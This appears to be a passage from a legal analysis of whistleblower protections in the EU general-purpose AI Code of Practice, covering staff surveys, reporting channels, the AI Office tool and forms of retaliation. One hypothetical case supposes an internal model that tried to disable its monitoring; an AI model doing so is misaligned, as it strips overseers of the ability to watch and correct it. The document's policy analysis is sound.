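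Published frameworks contained little about risk culture in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 providers and gave 8 of them 10% or lower on risk culture. The assessors were not especially demanding about leadership commitment, giving xAI 50% for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing its models. Google DeepMind scored 10%, having written only that its framework complements Google's existing practices. The scores cover what companies wrote, and the 12 include Meta, which has not signed the Code. They still suggest that many signatories would have to add to their published frameworks if the wider interpretation of Measure 1.1 is correct, unless the unredacted versions sent to the AI Office already contain more.

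### Whether Article 55(1) can support whistleblower measures

Some companies have argued that parts of the Code go further than the AI Act allows. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* complains of provisions "beyond AI Act requirements" that would use up finite risk management resources without clear added value. Meta gave a similar reason for refusing to sign. Neither complaint was aimed at whistleblowing, but the argument can be extended to it:

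1. The Code exists to help providers demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.
2. None of the four duties in Article 55(1) mentions how a company treats its staff.
3. Where the legislature wanted to protect whistleblowers, it did so expressly, in Article 87.
4. Indicator 7 also covers information about systemic risks when nobody has infringed the Act.
5. The drafters therefore added a protection that the legislature had not enacted.

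The reply starts from the breadth of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the sources of those risks and risks that may stem from a model's development. A decision to ignore a bad test result is part of development, and it can go unchallenged partly because staff are afraid. The drafters also cited recital 114 of the Act as a basis for Commitment 8. It gives risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes, as an example of how providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks. Although a recital cannot create a duty, it is good evidence of what the legislature meant by one.

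The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also offers expert support for treating culture as part of risk management. According to the report, organisational culture, leadership structure and incentives all affect a company's risk management efforts, and leadership commitment and incentives are often relevant to how its policies work in practice. This general observation does not establish that a rule against retaliation reduces systemic risk, but it makes it hard to argue that culture is irrelevant to mitigation.

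Two other replies are weak. The first is that the glossary counts Commitment 8 among the governance mitigations, but a voluntary code cannot expand Article 55(1) by defining its own terms. The second is that the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but a code can cover everything the Act requires and also contain measures the Act does not require.

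The objection's third premise is also open to doubt. Article 87 settles when the Directive applies to reports about the AI Act, but it does not settle whether a company's own risk management should take account of how staff raise concerns. The Act leaves room for disagreement here. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, has said that many of the most consequential provisions on advanced AI allow "more than one reasonable interpretation".

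How serious the objection is depends on which reading of Measure 8.3 is right. If signatories may omit any indicator, the Code imposes no whistleblower rule on them, and there is little to object to. If retaliation breaches the duty, the Code does constrain them, but it does so because retaliation damages the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, which Article 55(1) plainly covers. The dismissed evaluator's case fits this reasoning well, since the company's report to the AI Office understated information she had. The legal basis would be weaker if an employee had told the AI Office something it already knew and the retaliation had not affected what colleagues were willing to report.

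## Informing workers and checking that channels work

A rule against retaliation helps little if employees do not believe it or do not know where to report a concern. Indicators 4, 5 and 6 of Measure 8.3 cover what staff think about raising concerns, whether they use the company's reporting channels, and what the company tells them about whistleblowing. A signatory can collect the evidence from ordinary records, such as survey results, a log of reports and a dated email to staff, but all of these can make a company look healthier than it is.

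### Anonymous surveys

Indicator 4 is that anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's Framework. A company should ask about these separately, because an engineer can know where the reporting form is and still be afraid to fill it in. Some staff may also feel comfortable only because they have never had anything to report.

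Measure 8.3 does not set a response rate or say who should run the survey. If a company breaks down the results by team, the manager of six evaluators can probably guess who gave the one unhappy answer. If it reports only company-wide results, the evaluators' views are hard to pick out from those of several hundred sales staff, although the evaluators are more likely to see a systemic risk. A survey of current staff also misses everyone who has already left in frustration.

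A company may not want to ask staff hard questions in a survey, because the answers could show that it knew of potential harms and did not respond appropriately. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of AI companies, notes that a review that reveals this can create legal liability. The paper still recommends anonymous surveys, along with private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, because employees may otherwise censor themselves.

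Not every staff survey is relevant to indicator 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 50% on risk culture partly because its framework mentions surveying employees. But the survey covers employees' projections of future developments in AI, such as capability gains, so it doesn't show whether they dare to raise a concern.

Outside surveys give only a rough idea of how AI staff feel. In a Movchan Agency survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

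The 82% figure is poor evidence about any particular signatory because the question groups dangerous capabilities with inaccurate products, and some people who kept quiet in the meeting may have written to the risk team afterwards. The reasons they gave for keeping quiet are more useful. A company's promise not to dismiss anyone does not guarantee that other employers will hire them.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. It worked with Coventry University to develop a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey comes closer to indicator 4. Its questions cover barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To filter out impostors, AIWI relies on its recruitment methods, consistency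 checks and trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

AIWI's survey also shows how hard it is to promise anonymity convincingly. AIWI tells participants that it collects no metadata, but the same page says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false responses, which might deter a nervous employee from taking part. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, so its results would not show whether a particular signatory meets indicator 4.

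### Reporting channels that staff use

Indicator 5 is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports. The number of reports is hard to interpret. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that many reports could be a sign of widespread misconduct, while few could mean that employees think reporting is futile.

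Suppose a signatory receives 40 internal reports about systemic risk one year and 10 the next. It then surveys its staff anonymously, asking whether they had a concern that year and whether they reported it. The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity, everyone answers honestly and nobody files more than one report.

| Invented example | First year | Second year, fewer problems | Second year, more fear |
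|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with a concern | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| Reports | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of concerns reported | 80% | 83% | 20% |

The company's log is the same in both versions of the second year. Only the survey shows that in one version, 40 people had a concern and did not report it.

The company would still have to ask those 40 people why. Some may have been afraid, and others may not have known about the channel or expected a response. A few may have told their manager, who quickly fixed the problem, which is a good sign even though it lowers the number of reports. The version with fewer problems also needs checking, because fewer people would have been looking for problems if the company had halved its evaluation team.

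Fear can also distort the survey. If 30 of the 40 silent employees did not answer it, the company would find only 20 people with concerns, 10 of whom had reported them. The reporting rate would appear to be 50% instead of 20%. The company would still see a clear fall from 80%, but it would underestimate how many people were keeping quiet.

Events outside the survey can help explain a fall in reports. AIWI identified sixteen cases within a year in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If a company's internal reports fall while more of its staff talk to the press, the company should suspect that staff have lost confidence in its channels. A recent dismissal can also discourage reports, even if the reason is disputed. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), describes OpenAI's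 dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers deny. Colleagues who are unsure whom to believe may keep their own concerns to themselves.

Research on other industries also suggests that a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and web-based reporting systems. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and lawsuits, and for smaller amounts, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption resource centre. They were also typically older and more profitable, according to an article the researchers wrote for NAVEX Global (2018).

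These correlations do not establish that reporting systems prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and stay out of court. Stubben and Welch (2018) conclude in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems, which fits their data. They also write that more reports indicate an effort by management to get ahead of problems, which is plausible but not proven by the correlations.

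It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to AI developers. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which an investigator can often confirm from records or witnesses. Months of testing may not settle whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for AI developers, because a systemic risk can be serious long before it has harmed anyone who could sue.

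The research is still a good reason not to aim for zero reports. Many of the leadership teams that compliance officers described to Stubben and Welch had that goal. The researchers point out that a company can easily reach it by not telling employees about the system or by making them uncomfortable using it. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

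It is harder to measure whether a company acts appropriately on reports than whether it receives them. A company can close every case within a week without investigating any of them. It can also act appropriately on a report it rejects, if a competent person examined the claim and found it mistaken. The best check is to follow a sample of reports from the first message to the outcome. If an evaluator reported that a test had used the wrong version of a model, the file should show who looked into it, whether they reran the test and what they told the evaluator.

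### The yearly notice

Indicator 6, on the yearly notice and an accessible policy, is the easiest of the three to document because an email and a link are enough. However, these do not prove that anyone read or understood the policy.

Some AI employees evidently do not know their company's whistleblowing rules. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust the internal systems. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI has a cause to promote and does not say how many interviews it held, so the interviews are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

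To check whether its notice worked, a company could use the survey under indicator 4, a month after the email, to ask staff where they would report a concern about their own manager. If most of them do not know, the notice satisfied indicator 6 but did little to inform them. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study that similarly recommends that regulators check whether companies follow ethical safeguards in practice, not only whether their documentation is correct.

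A policy on the company intranet is probably "readily available" to employees, but they may worry that the company can see who has opened it, and former employees and outside contractors may have no access. Publishing the policy on a public website solves both problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a questionnaire that asks AI companies whether their policy is publicly accessible without login credentials. New employees should also receive the policy when they join, since someone hired just after the yearly notice could otherwise wait almost twelve months for it.

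### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

Indicator 6 does not require a company to mention that workers can report to the AI Office. The Code appeared four months before the Commission opened the AI Office's reporting tool on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025).

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the tool is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report harmful practices or violations of the AI Act anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the progress of their report and answer questions from the AI Office without revealing who they are. The AI Office also promises a high standard of confidentiality and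 has internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and that the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days and reporting the results of its investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI, which had given limited advice on the channel's policies, cautioned that it could not verify the protections in practice.

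Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning at the launch that workers had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a potential breach of the AI Act. The Commission added that the Whistleblower Directive, which protects against retaliation, would cover such reports from 2 August 2026.

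PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the Commission last updated its page on the tool on 31 July 2026. The page covers anonymity and confidentiality but not legal protection, although the new protection was due to start two days later. A company's own policy could usefully explain that protection.

It should also direct workers to the right tool, since the AI Office has other channels with similar names. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves and give contact details. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that this tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55. A third channel covers those duties, but it is for companies that build on someone else's model, and it is not anonymous either.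 An engineer who chose the wrong form could reveal her name and still have her complaint rejected as out of scope.

A policy can satisfy indicator 6 without mentioning the whistleblower tool, because the indicator concerns how often the company informs workers and how easily they can find the policy, and Measure 8.3 sets no minimum content for the policy. The drafters also dropped the AI Office mailbox from the final text. However, in Samwald and colleagues' wording of Measure 9.1, signatories tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office.

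The best argument for including the AI Office's tool is the purpose of Measure 8.3, which is to promote a healthy risk culture. Indicator 7's protection for people who take information to the authorities is of little use to workers who do not know how to contact them. A company that leaves out the AI Office therefore satisfies indicator 6 but has weaker evidence of a healthy risk culture. A policy that required workers to get permission before contacting an authority would be worse than no policy, because workers might wrongly believe they had to comply.

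AIWI expects companies will need to educate their employees about the tool. The Whistleblower Directive supports this better than the Code does. Under Article 9, employers that must have internal channels must also give clear information about external reporting, including reporting to EU bodies where relevant.

### What a useful policy tells a worker

AIWI's *AI Companies* lists what AIWI wants companies to publish: who is protected, which wrongdoing is covered, how to report it, how the company investigates, what support reporters receive and what external options they have. A policy that explains these points in detail is more useful to someone deciding whether to report a systemic risk than one that only mentions them.

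The policy should first state which concerns it covers. A policy limited to illegal conduct could miss serious systemic risks. In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI warns that the law may not protect someone who reports a violation of the company's own safety rules. It recommends that the company include such reports in its policy and give workers rights they can enforce in court. A signatory's policy should therefore cover departures from its Framework, as well as systemic risks that arise without any rule being broken. xAI's framework protects employees who go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", but that wording might exclude a flawed risk assessment for a model still months from release.

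Workers also need to know who will read their report. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company. A human resources department may not understand a technical concern. The policy should name a recipient who is independent of product launches and has access to technical expertise, and an alternative for reports about that person.

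Deadlines for replying to reports should suit the pace of AI development. The Directive allows up to three months for feedback, which may be reasonable for an accounting complaint, but a company could release a model long before then. A good policy would have a faster procedure for concerns about an upcoming release and name someone with the authority to delay the release.

Most people will probably try an internal channel first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards to whistleblowers, and AIWI cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of recipients had first raised their concerns inside their organisation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found a similar pattern in 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, in which whistleblowers tended to move towards more independent, external actors over time. Of these whistleblowers,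 only 13% reported anonymously, and whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57%. Both sets of cases are unrepresentative, since SEC rewards go only to successful whistleblowers and the case studies rely on public information. A concern that a company resolved quietly is unlikely to appear in either.

The policy should explain the external reporting routes before a worker needs them. It should link to the AI Office's tool and the relevant national authority, and state that workers need not report internally first. It should also warn staff outside the EU that their protection is limited. AIWI points out that an employee in California can use the AI Office's tool but would not gain EU protection against retaliation.

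Confidentiality agreements need a particularly clear explanation, because a worker who reads one literally may think it forbids any report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In June that year, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

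A whistleblower policy should state that no employment contract, severance agreement or equity plan prevents a person from reporting systemic risks to the authorities, and that the company will not sue or withhold equity over such a report. The company should repeat this in the agreements, because a departing employee with a deadline to sign a severance offer may not think to look up the policy.

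## What counts as retaliation, and who is covered

Indicator 7 of Measure 8.3 addresses whether a company may punish a worker for reporting, including through the AI Office's reporting tool. The indicator is an example rather than an outright promise, and its protection depends on who reports, what they report, whom they tell and whether they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

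### The person and the work

"Any person" covers employees, former employees, contractors, interns and board members. It may also cover companies. Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" in the glossary as "a natural or legal person" free from the signatory's control, so "person" in indicator 7 could include a testing firm that loses its contract after a report.

The main limit is that the information must come from "work-related activities performed for the Signatory". This does not require an employment contract. An engineer at a cloud company who maintains the signatory's servers probably qualifies. So does a salesperson who finds a worrying test result in a shared folder, because the information need not relate to her own job. An engineer at a software company that builds on the model probably does not qualify, even if she knows a great deal about how the model fails, because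 she works on her own employer's product. A job applicant who hears about a risk in an interview probably does not qualify either, because he has not yet done any work for the signatory.

AIWI explains that the AI Office's tool is open to anyone who gained the information in a professional context, so some people who can use it fall outside indicator 7.

People close to the reporter are also weakly protected. UNODC's *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a toolkit on protection laws from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, covers third parties at risk of retaliation separately from coverage beyond employees. Indicator 7 names only the person who publishes or provides the information. If a company dismisses the reporter's husband, who works in another team, this may be indirect action against her, but the wording does not protect him in his own right.

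A company can also punish the wrong person. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports, so managers may have to guess who sent one. If they wrongly suspect and dismiss an employee, the wording of Measure 8.3 does not cover her, because she has not provided any information. Protecting her would still serve the measure's purpose, since her colleagues will be just as afraid to report a risk as if the company had guessed correctly.

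### The authorities

The glossary does not define "competent authorities", but any sensible reading of the term includes the AI Office. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and can demand information, require corrective measures and impose sanctions, according to *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. A company could argue, though weakly, that the drafters left the AI Office out of indicator 7 on purpose, since the European Commission's third draft named the AI Office and, as appropriate, national competent authorities, and the final text still names both in Commitment 9, on serious incidents.

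The Code also omits the word "national", which may widen the group of competent authorities. Even with no role under the AI Act, a police force or cybersecurity agency could be a competent authority for a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

Workers may still report to the wrong authority. The Act divides responsibilities among the Commission, the AI Office, national authorities and other bodies, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* points out, so the right channel varies. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office tells whistleblowers within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle their case. If indicator 7 covered only reports that reached the right authority, a worker who had already taken the risk of reporting might wait almost three weeks to learn whether it covered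 her. A reasonable choice of authority should be enough, but the wording does not provide for this, because its condition of reasonable grounds concerns only whether the information is true.

### The risk and the grounds for believing it

The information must be about systemic risks stemming from the signatory's models, so a report about copyright or unpaid overtime does not qualify. Every signatory's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory may identify others. Commitment 6 also treats the theft of a model as a source of systemic risk, so a report about badly protected model weights qualifies.

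Reports about a company's procedures are harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator tells the AI Office that managers left a bad test result out of the Model Report, the document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The evaluator's report should count, even though the company could argue that it only concerns paperwork. The omission gives the AI Office a false picture of the risk, and recital (i) calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment of systemic risks.

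The condition on belief concerns the truth of the information, not the reporter's motives, so an employee who is angry about a missed promotion can meet it. She also does not have to show that the danger is imminent or that she complained to her manager first.

"Veracity" is an awkward word for risks, however. Whether a model gave working attack code in 7 of 20 attempts is a matter of fact, but an estimate that it has a 5% chance of causing a major attack within a year is not true or false in the same way, and two competent researchers could disagree about it. The sensible test is whether the reporter had good grounds for the facts and a defensible way of getting from them to the estimate. In Recital (g), on the precautionary principle, signatories recognise that scientific data may not yet allow a complete assessment of some systemic risks, which supports this test.

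### Whether "publishing" covers disclosure to the public

The largest uncertainty in indicator 7 is whether it covers people who go public. In the full sentence, the words "to competent authorities" come well after "publishing or providing information". On a narrow reading, they apply to both verbs, and indicator 7 covers only people who address an authority. On a wide reading, they apply only to "providing", so indicator 7 also covers people who publish information in, for example, a blog post or newspaper article.

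The wide reading fits the ordinary meaning of "publish", which is to make something public. Grammar permits it too. In "people baking or selling bread to tourists", only the selling involves tourists. Elsewhere in the Chapter, Samwald and colleagues use "publish" for material on a website and "provide" for documents that go to the AI Office. The third draft had only "providing", and the drafters added "publishing" between March and July 2025, presumably for a reason. The addition would change almost nothing if it referred only to authorities. The principle of *effet utile*, which the European Commission's study of Commitment 8 takes into account, counts against an interpretation that leaves a word without effect.

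The narrow reading also has good arguments. The two verbs share an object, and the sentence names only one kind of recipient. "Publishing" to an authority is unusual, but it could describe an open letter to the AI Office, and in English defamation law a person publishes a statement by communicating it to anyone other than the person it is about.

The best argument for the narrow reading comes from Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release. Signatories give independent outside evaluators free access to their models, and they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' testing or publication of findings. The protection has five conditions. Evaluators must:

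- not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- not intentionally misuse sensitive user data in violation of EU law;
- not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can hold up publication for at most 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

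Where the drafters clearly meant to protect publication, they attached detailed conditions. On the wide reading, an insider with far more sensitive knowledge could publish immediately, needing only reasonable grounds for her belief. The drafters are unlikely to have intended that without explaining it, especially since the Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

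The Chapter's purpose supports protecting an employee who warns the public that a model's safeguards fail, but not one who publishes a method for defeating them. Publication can force a company to deal with a danger that an authority has ignored, and it lets outside researchers check the claim. But a post that explains how to defeat the safeguards could cause the harm its author fears. Indicator 7 does not distinguish between these two cases.

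The narrow reading is slightly more convincing, mainly because of Measure 3.5. However, it gives the word "publishing" little effect, and the AI Office could still favour the wide reading in its guidance. A worker deciding whether to call a journalist should therefore not count on indicator 7. A company should not rely too heavily on the narrow reading either, because suing an employee over a careful public warning would make it harder to show that staff can challenge decisions, as in indicator 2.

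### How an AI developer could retaliate

Indicator 7 rules out retaliation "in any form, including any direct or indirect detrimental action". Under the glossary's definition of "including", such action is part of the minimum, and the five forms listed after it are examples. UNOPS's *Protection against retaliation* (2022), the policy of a UN agency that manages projects, also covers "any direct or indirect detrimental action", but links it to adverse effects on employment. Indicator 7 has no such link, which helps people who have already left the company.

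The five named forms could look like this at an AI developer:

- **Termination:** the company adds an evaluator to a round of layoffs that it had planned for other reasons.
- **Demotion:** a researcher keeps her title and salary but moves from testing unreleased models to documenting old ones.
- **Legal action:** the company sues a former engineer over his confidentiality agreement, or has its lawyers threaten to.
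- **Negative evaluations** (of staff, not of models): a manager who praised an engineer's judgement in spring criticises it in autumn, and her bonus shrinks.
- **Hostile work environment:** executives tell a team that a colleague's report has delayed the launch and endangered everyone's shares.

Loss of unvested equity is not on the list, but it is plainly detrimental. Equity vests when an employee has stayed long enough to keep it. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth €2 million that vest in equal monthly parts over four years, and the company dismisses her after 18 months. She keeps 18/48 of the shares, worth €750,000, and loses €1.25 million. Even if the company later pays her a year's salary of €200,000 as compensation, she is more than €1 million worse off. The company could also keep employing her but leave her out of the next share grant, or bar her from a sale in which employees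 can turn their shares into cash.

If a company dismisses an employee in retaliation, the unvested equity she loses is part of the harm, even if the share plan cancels unvested equity for everyone who leaves. The company can fairly cite that rule if she resigned for a better job.

Cuts to computing resources are harder to notice. A test that takes two days on 64 processors takes 32 days on four, if the work divides evenly. A manager can cut a researcher's allocation so that her results arrive after the launch, then criticise her for missing the deadline. If she has responsibilities for systemic risk, the cut also conflicts with the allocation of resources under Measure 8.2.

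The company might describe the same step as a security measure. The Chapter's definition of insider threats mentions "disgruntled employees", and signatories are to limit access to unreleased model parameters and check authorisations at least every six months. A company could easily present a whistleblower in open conflict with her managers as a threat. However, the definition covers hostile operations and accidental leaks, and sending information about a risk to a competent authority is neither. The company's case would be stronger if it had removed access from everyone in her role during a regular review, and weaker if only she lost access, a week after her report.

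A company that sues an employee for breach of confidentiality after she reports to the authority will probably argue that it is enforcing a contract, not punishing the report. If the report was the only breach, enforcing the contract is punishing the report. The company's argument is much stronger if she also copied model weights to her home computer, because the copy creates a separate danger. The company might also cite recital (d), which preserves confidentiality obligations "to the extent required by Union law", but the recital does not help it enforce a contract that goes further than EU law requires.

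In all these cases, someone has to decide whether the company acted because of the report. Unlike the Directive, Indicator 7 has no rule on who must prove this.

### Concerns raised only inside the company

Indicator 7 does not expressly cover a person who raises a concern only with a manager, the risk team or the board. Two other indicators cover part of this gap. Under indicator 2, the company allows "clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk", which it fails to do if it demotes an engineer for challenging a launch decision. Under indicator 5, the company acts appropriately on internal reports, and punishing the person who made the report would not be appropriate.

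However, these indicators protect an individual less than indicator 7 does. They describe the company as a whole, so one act of retaliation may not affect whether it meets them, and they do not list prohibited acts. Indicator 5 also concerns what happens to reports, so a company could fix the problem an engineer reported and still block her promotion for having embarrassed the head of research.

Indicator 7 is also unclear about workers who are dismissed before they report. Suppose the engineer tells her manager that she will go to the AI Office on Monday, and the company dismisses her the Friday before. A literal reader could conclude that the indicator does not cover her because she has not yet provided anything to an authority, although letting a company avoid the indicator by acting quickly would defeat its purpose.

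The gap gives workers a reason to contact the AI Office first, or to send it a copy of their internal report. Most companies would prefer to hear about a problem before the regulator does. They can encourage workers to come to them first by extending the protection to internal reports in their own whistleblower policies.

### A contractor at an outside evaluation firm

A signatory hires a firm to test a model before release. One of the firm's contractors finds that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and tells the AI Office. The signatory then asks the firm to take her off the project. The Code's wording strongly supports her claim to protection. She counts as "any person", and she acquired the information through work for the signatory, even though she has no contract with it. The signatory's pressure on the firm is an indirect detrimental action.

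Her position would be different if she had applied for free access under Measure 3.5 to study a released model. The company could argue that she was doing her own research, not work "performed for the Signatory". But if she qualified as an independent external evaluator, she would have the stronger protection of Measure 3.5, which is worded as something signatories "will" do and covers publication. Cutting off her access as punishment would be technical retaliation. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was more explicit about evaluators who test models before release and included "restrictions of model access" in its guarantees of non-retaliation.

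Neither provision clearly settles whether a company may refuse to hire the firm again. Such a refusal is not legal or technical retaliation under Measure 3.5. It could be a detrimental action under indicator 7, but a company has many legitimate reasons for choosing another supplier.

### A former employee who speaks to a journalist

A safety researcher leaves a signatory and tells a newspaper that the company ignored evidence of dangerous capabilities. The company cancels his remaining equity and sues him, both of which are clearly detrimental. Having left does not exclude him from indicator 7, because he acquired the information while working for the company.

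On the narrow reading of "publishing", he is still outside the indicator because he did not go to an authority. The wide reading helps him if he wrote an article under his own name. If he was an anonymous source, even the wide reading may not cover him, because the newspaper published the information and he gave it to a journalist, who is not a competent authority.

If he had sent the same evidence to the AI Office a month earlier, indicator 7 would cover that report. The company would then say it was suing over the interview. The wording does not make clear how to treat a company that sued over both the report and the interview.

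### A researcher whose report proves mistaken

Suppose a researcher reports that a model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, after running the test twice and keeping the logs. The test questions later turn out to have leaked into the training data, so the model had memorised the answers. The Code's wording still supports protecting her, because it requires reasonable grounds, not a correct conclusion.

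She would lose that support if she had invented the results or passed on a rumour. UNOPS likewise excludes unsubstantiated rumours from protection and treats intentionally false reports as misconduct. A careless but honest researcher is a harder case, because sincerity alone is not enough and indicator 7 does not specify how much checking she had to do. The amount should depend on what she was able to check. If the company denied her access to the training data, it cannot fairly blame her for missing the leak.

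The wording also doesn't specify when her grounds must be reasonable. The natural reading is when she makes the report, as under the Directive. If the company shows her the leaked questions and she repeats the claim to the AI Office without mentioning them, she no longer has reasonable grounds for the second report.

### A report about a model used only inside the company

Suppose an engineer warns the AI Office that a model his company uses only internally has tried to disable its monitoring. Several parts of the Chapter support him. The Chapter's systemic risks include loss of control, its glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and recital (a) extends risk management to development before a model reaches the market.

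The company could argue that its internal model is not one of the "models" in indicator 7. In the Chapter, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. As *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) notes, Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

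That argument fails if the internal model is a version of one already on the market, because the glossary counts different versions as the same model. It is stronger for a separate research model that the company never intends to release. In their notes on the second draft, the drafters acknowledged that companies might train some models solely for internal purposes. The case is less clear for a research model that writes code or prepares training data for a released model, since a fault in it could create a systemic risk in the released one. It would help the engineer to explain that connection in his report.

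### A report to the UK AI Security Institute

A researcher in London sends her evidence to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This is probably the weakest of the five cases, although Indicator 7 does not limit "competent authorities" to the EU. The institute has the expertise to examine her claim, but "competent" in EU law normally refers to legal powers rather than skill, and the institute is not a regulator, even in Britain. The wide reading of "publishing" does not help her either, because her report is confidential.

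The Chapter does give bodies of this kind a role. Under Measure 2.1, signatories take account of relevant information from initiatives such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. The researcher's information could therefore be useful for risk assessment, which is a purposive argument for protecting her, but this role does not make the institute an authority.

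A foreign regulator with enforcement powers would be a better candidate, though the wording does not settle that case either. An authority may also accept a report without being able to protect the person who sends it. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, notes that US regulators accept tips from overseas despite having limited powers to protect informants. The researcher can improve her position by sending the same evidence to the AI Office, since indicator 7 would cover at least that report.

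## How the Code fits with statutory protection

Under recital (d) of the Safety and Security Chapter, Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to any obligations" under EU whistleblower law. This is a standard EU phrase for a provision that leaves other rules unchanged. Measure 8.3 can therefore add to a signatory's duties towards whistleblowers but cannot replace or narrow them.

This matters most where the Code protects less than the law. Suppose a signatory in Berlin demotes an engineer after she tells her manager that the company failed to report a serious incident. She has not contacted an authority, so the company may argue that the demotion is consistent with indicator 7. That argument would not help it in a German court, which would apply the German law implementing the Directive, and the Directive protects internal reports.

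A company could not use the Code to avoid statutory whistleblower protection even without recital (d), because a voluntary code cannot amend a directive or a national statute. Under Article 3(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), more specific reporting rules take precedence only if they are in EU acts listed in the directive's annex, and the Code is not an EU act. The recital mainly helps rebut the claim that the Code, as a text written for AI companies, displaces the general law.

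Under Article 24 of the Directive, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit the Directive's rights. This includes the whistleblower protection policy in indicator 6. If that policy requires staff in the EU to wait 30 days before contacting an authority, a worker who ignores the waiting period keeps her protection.

### Article 87 and its start date

Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of AI Act infringements and to the protection of people who make them. The reason given in Recital 172 is that EU law should protect these whistleblowers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Without Article 87, a whistleblower would have to show that the infringement also fell within an area the Directive already covers, such as product safety or data protection.

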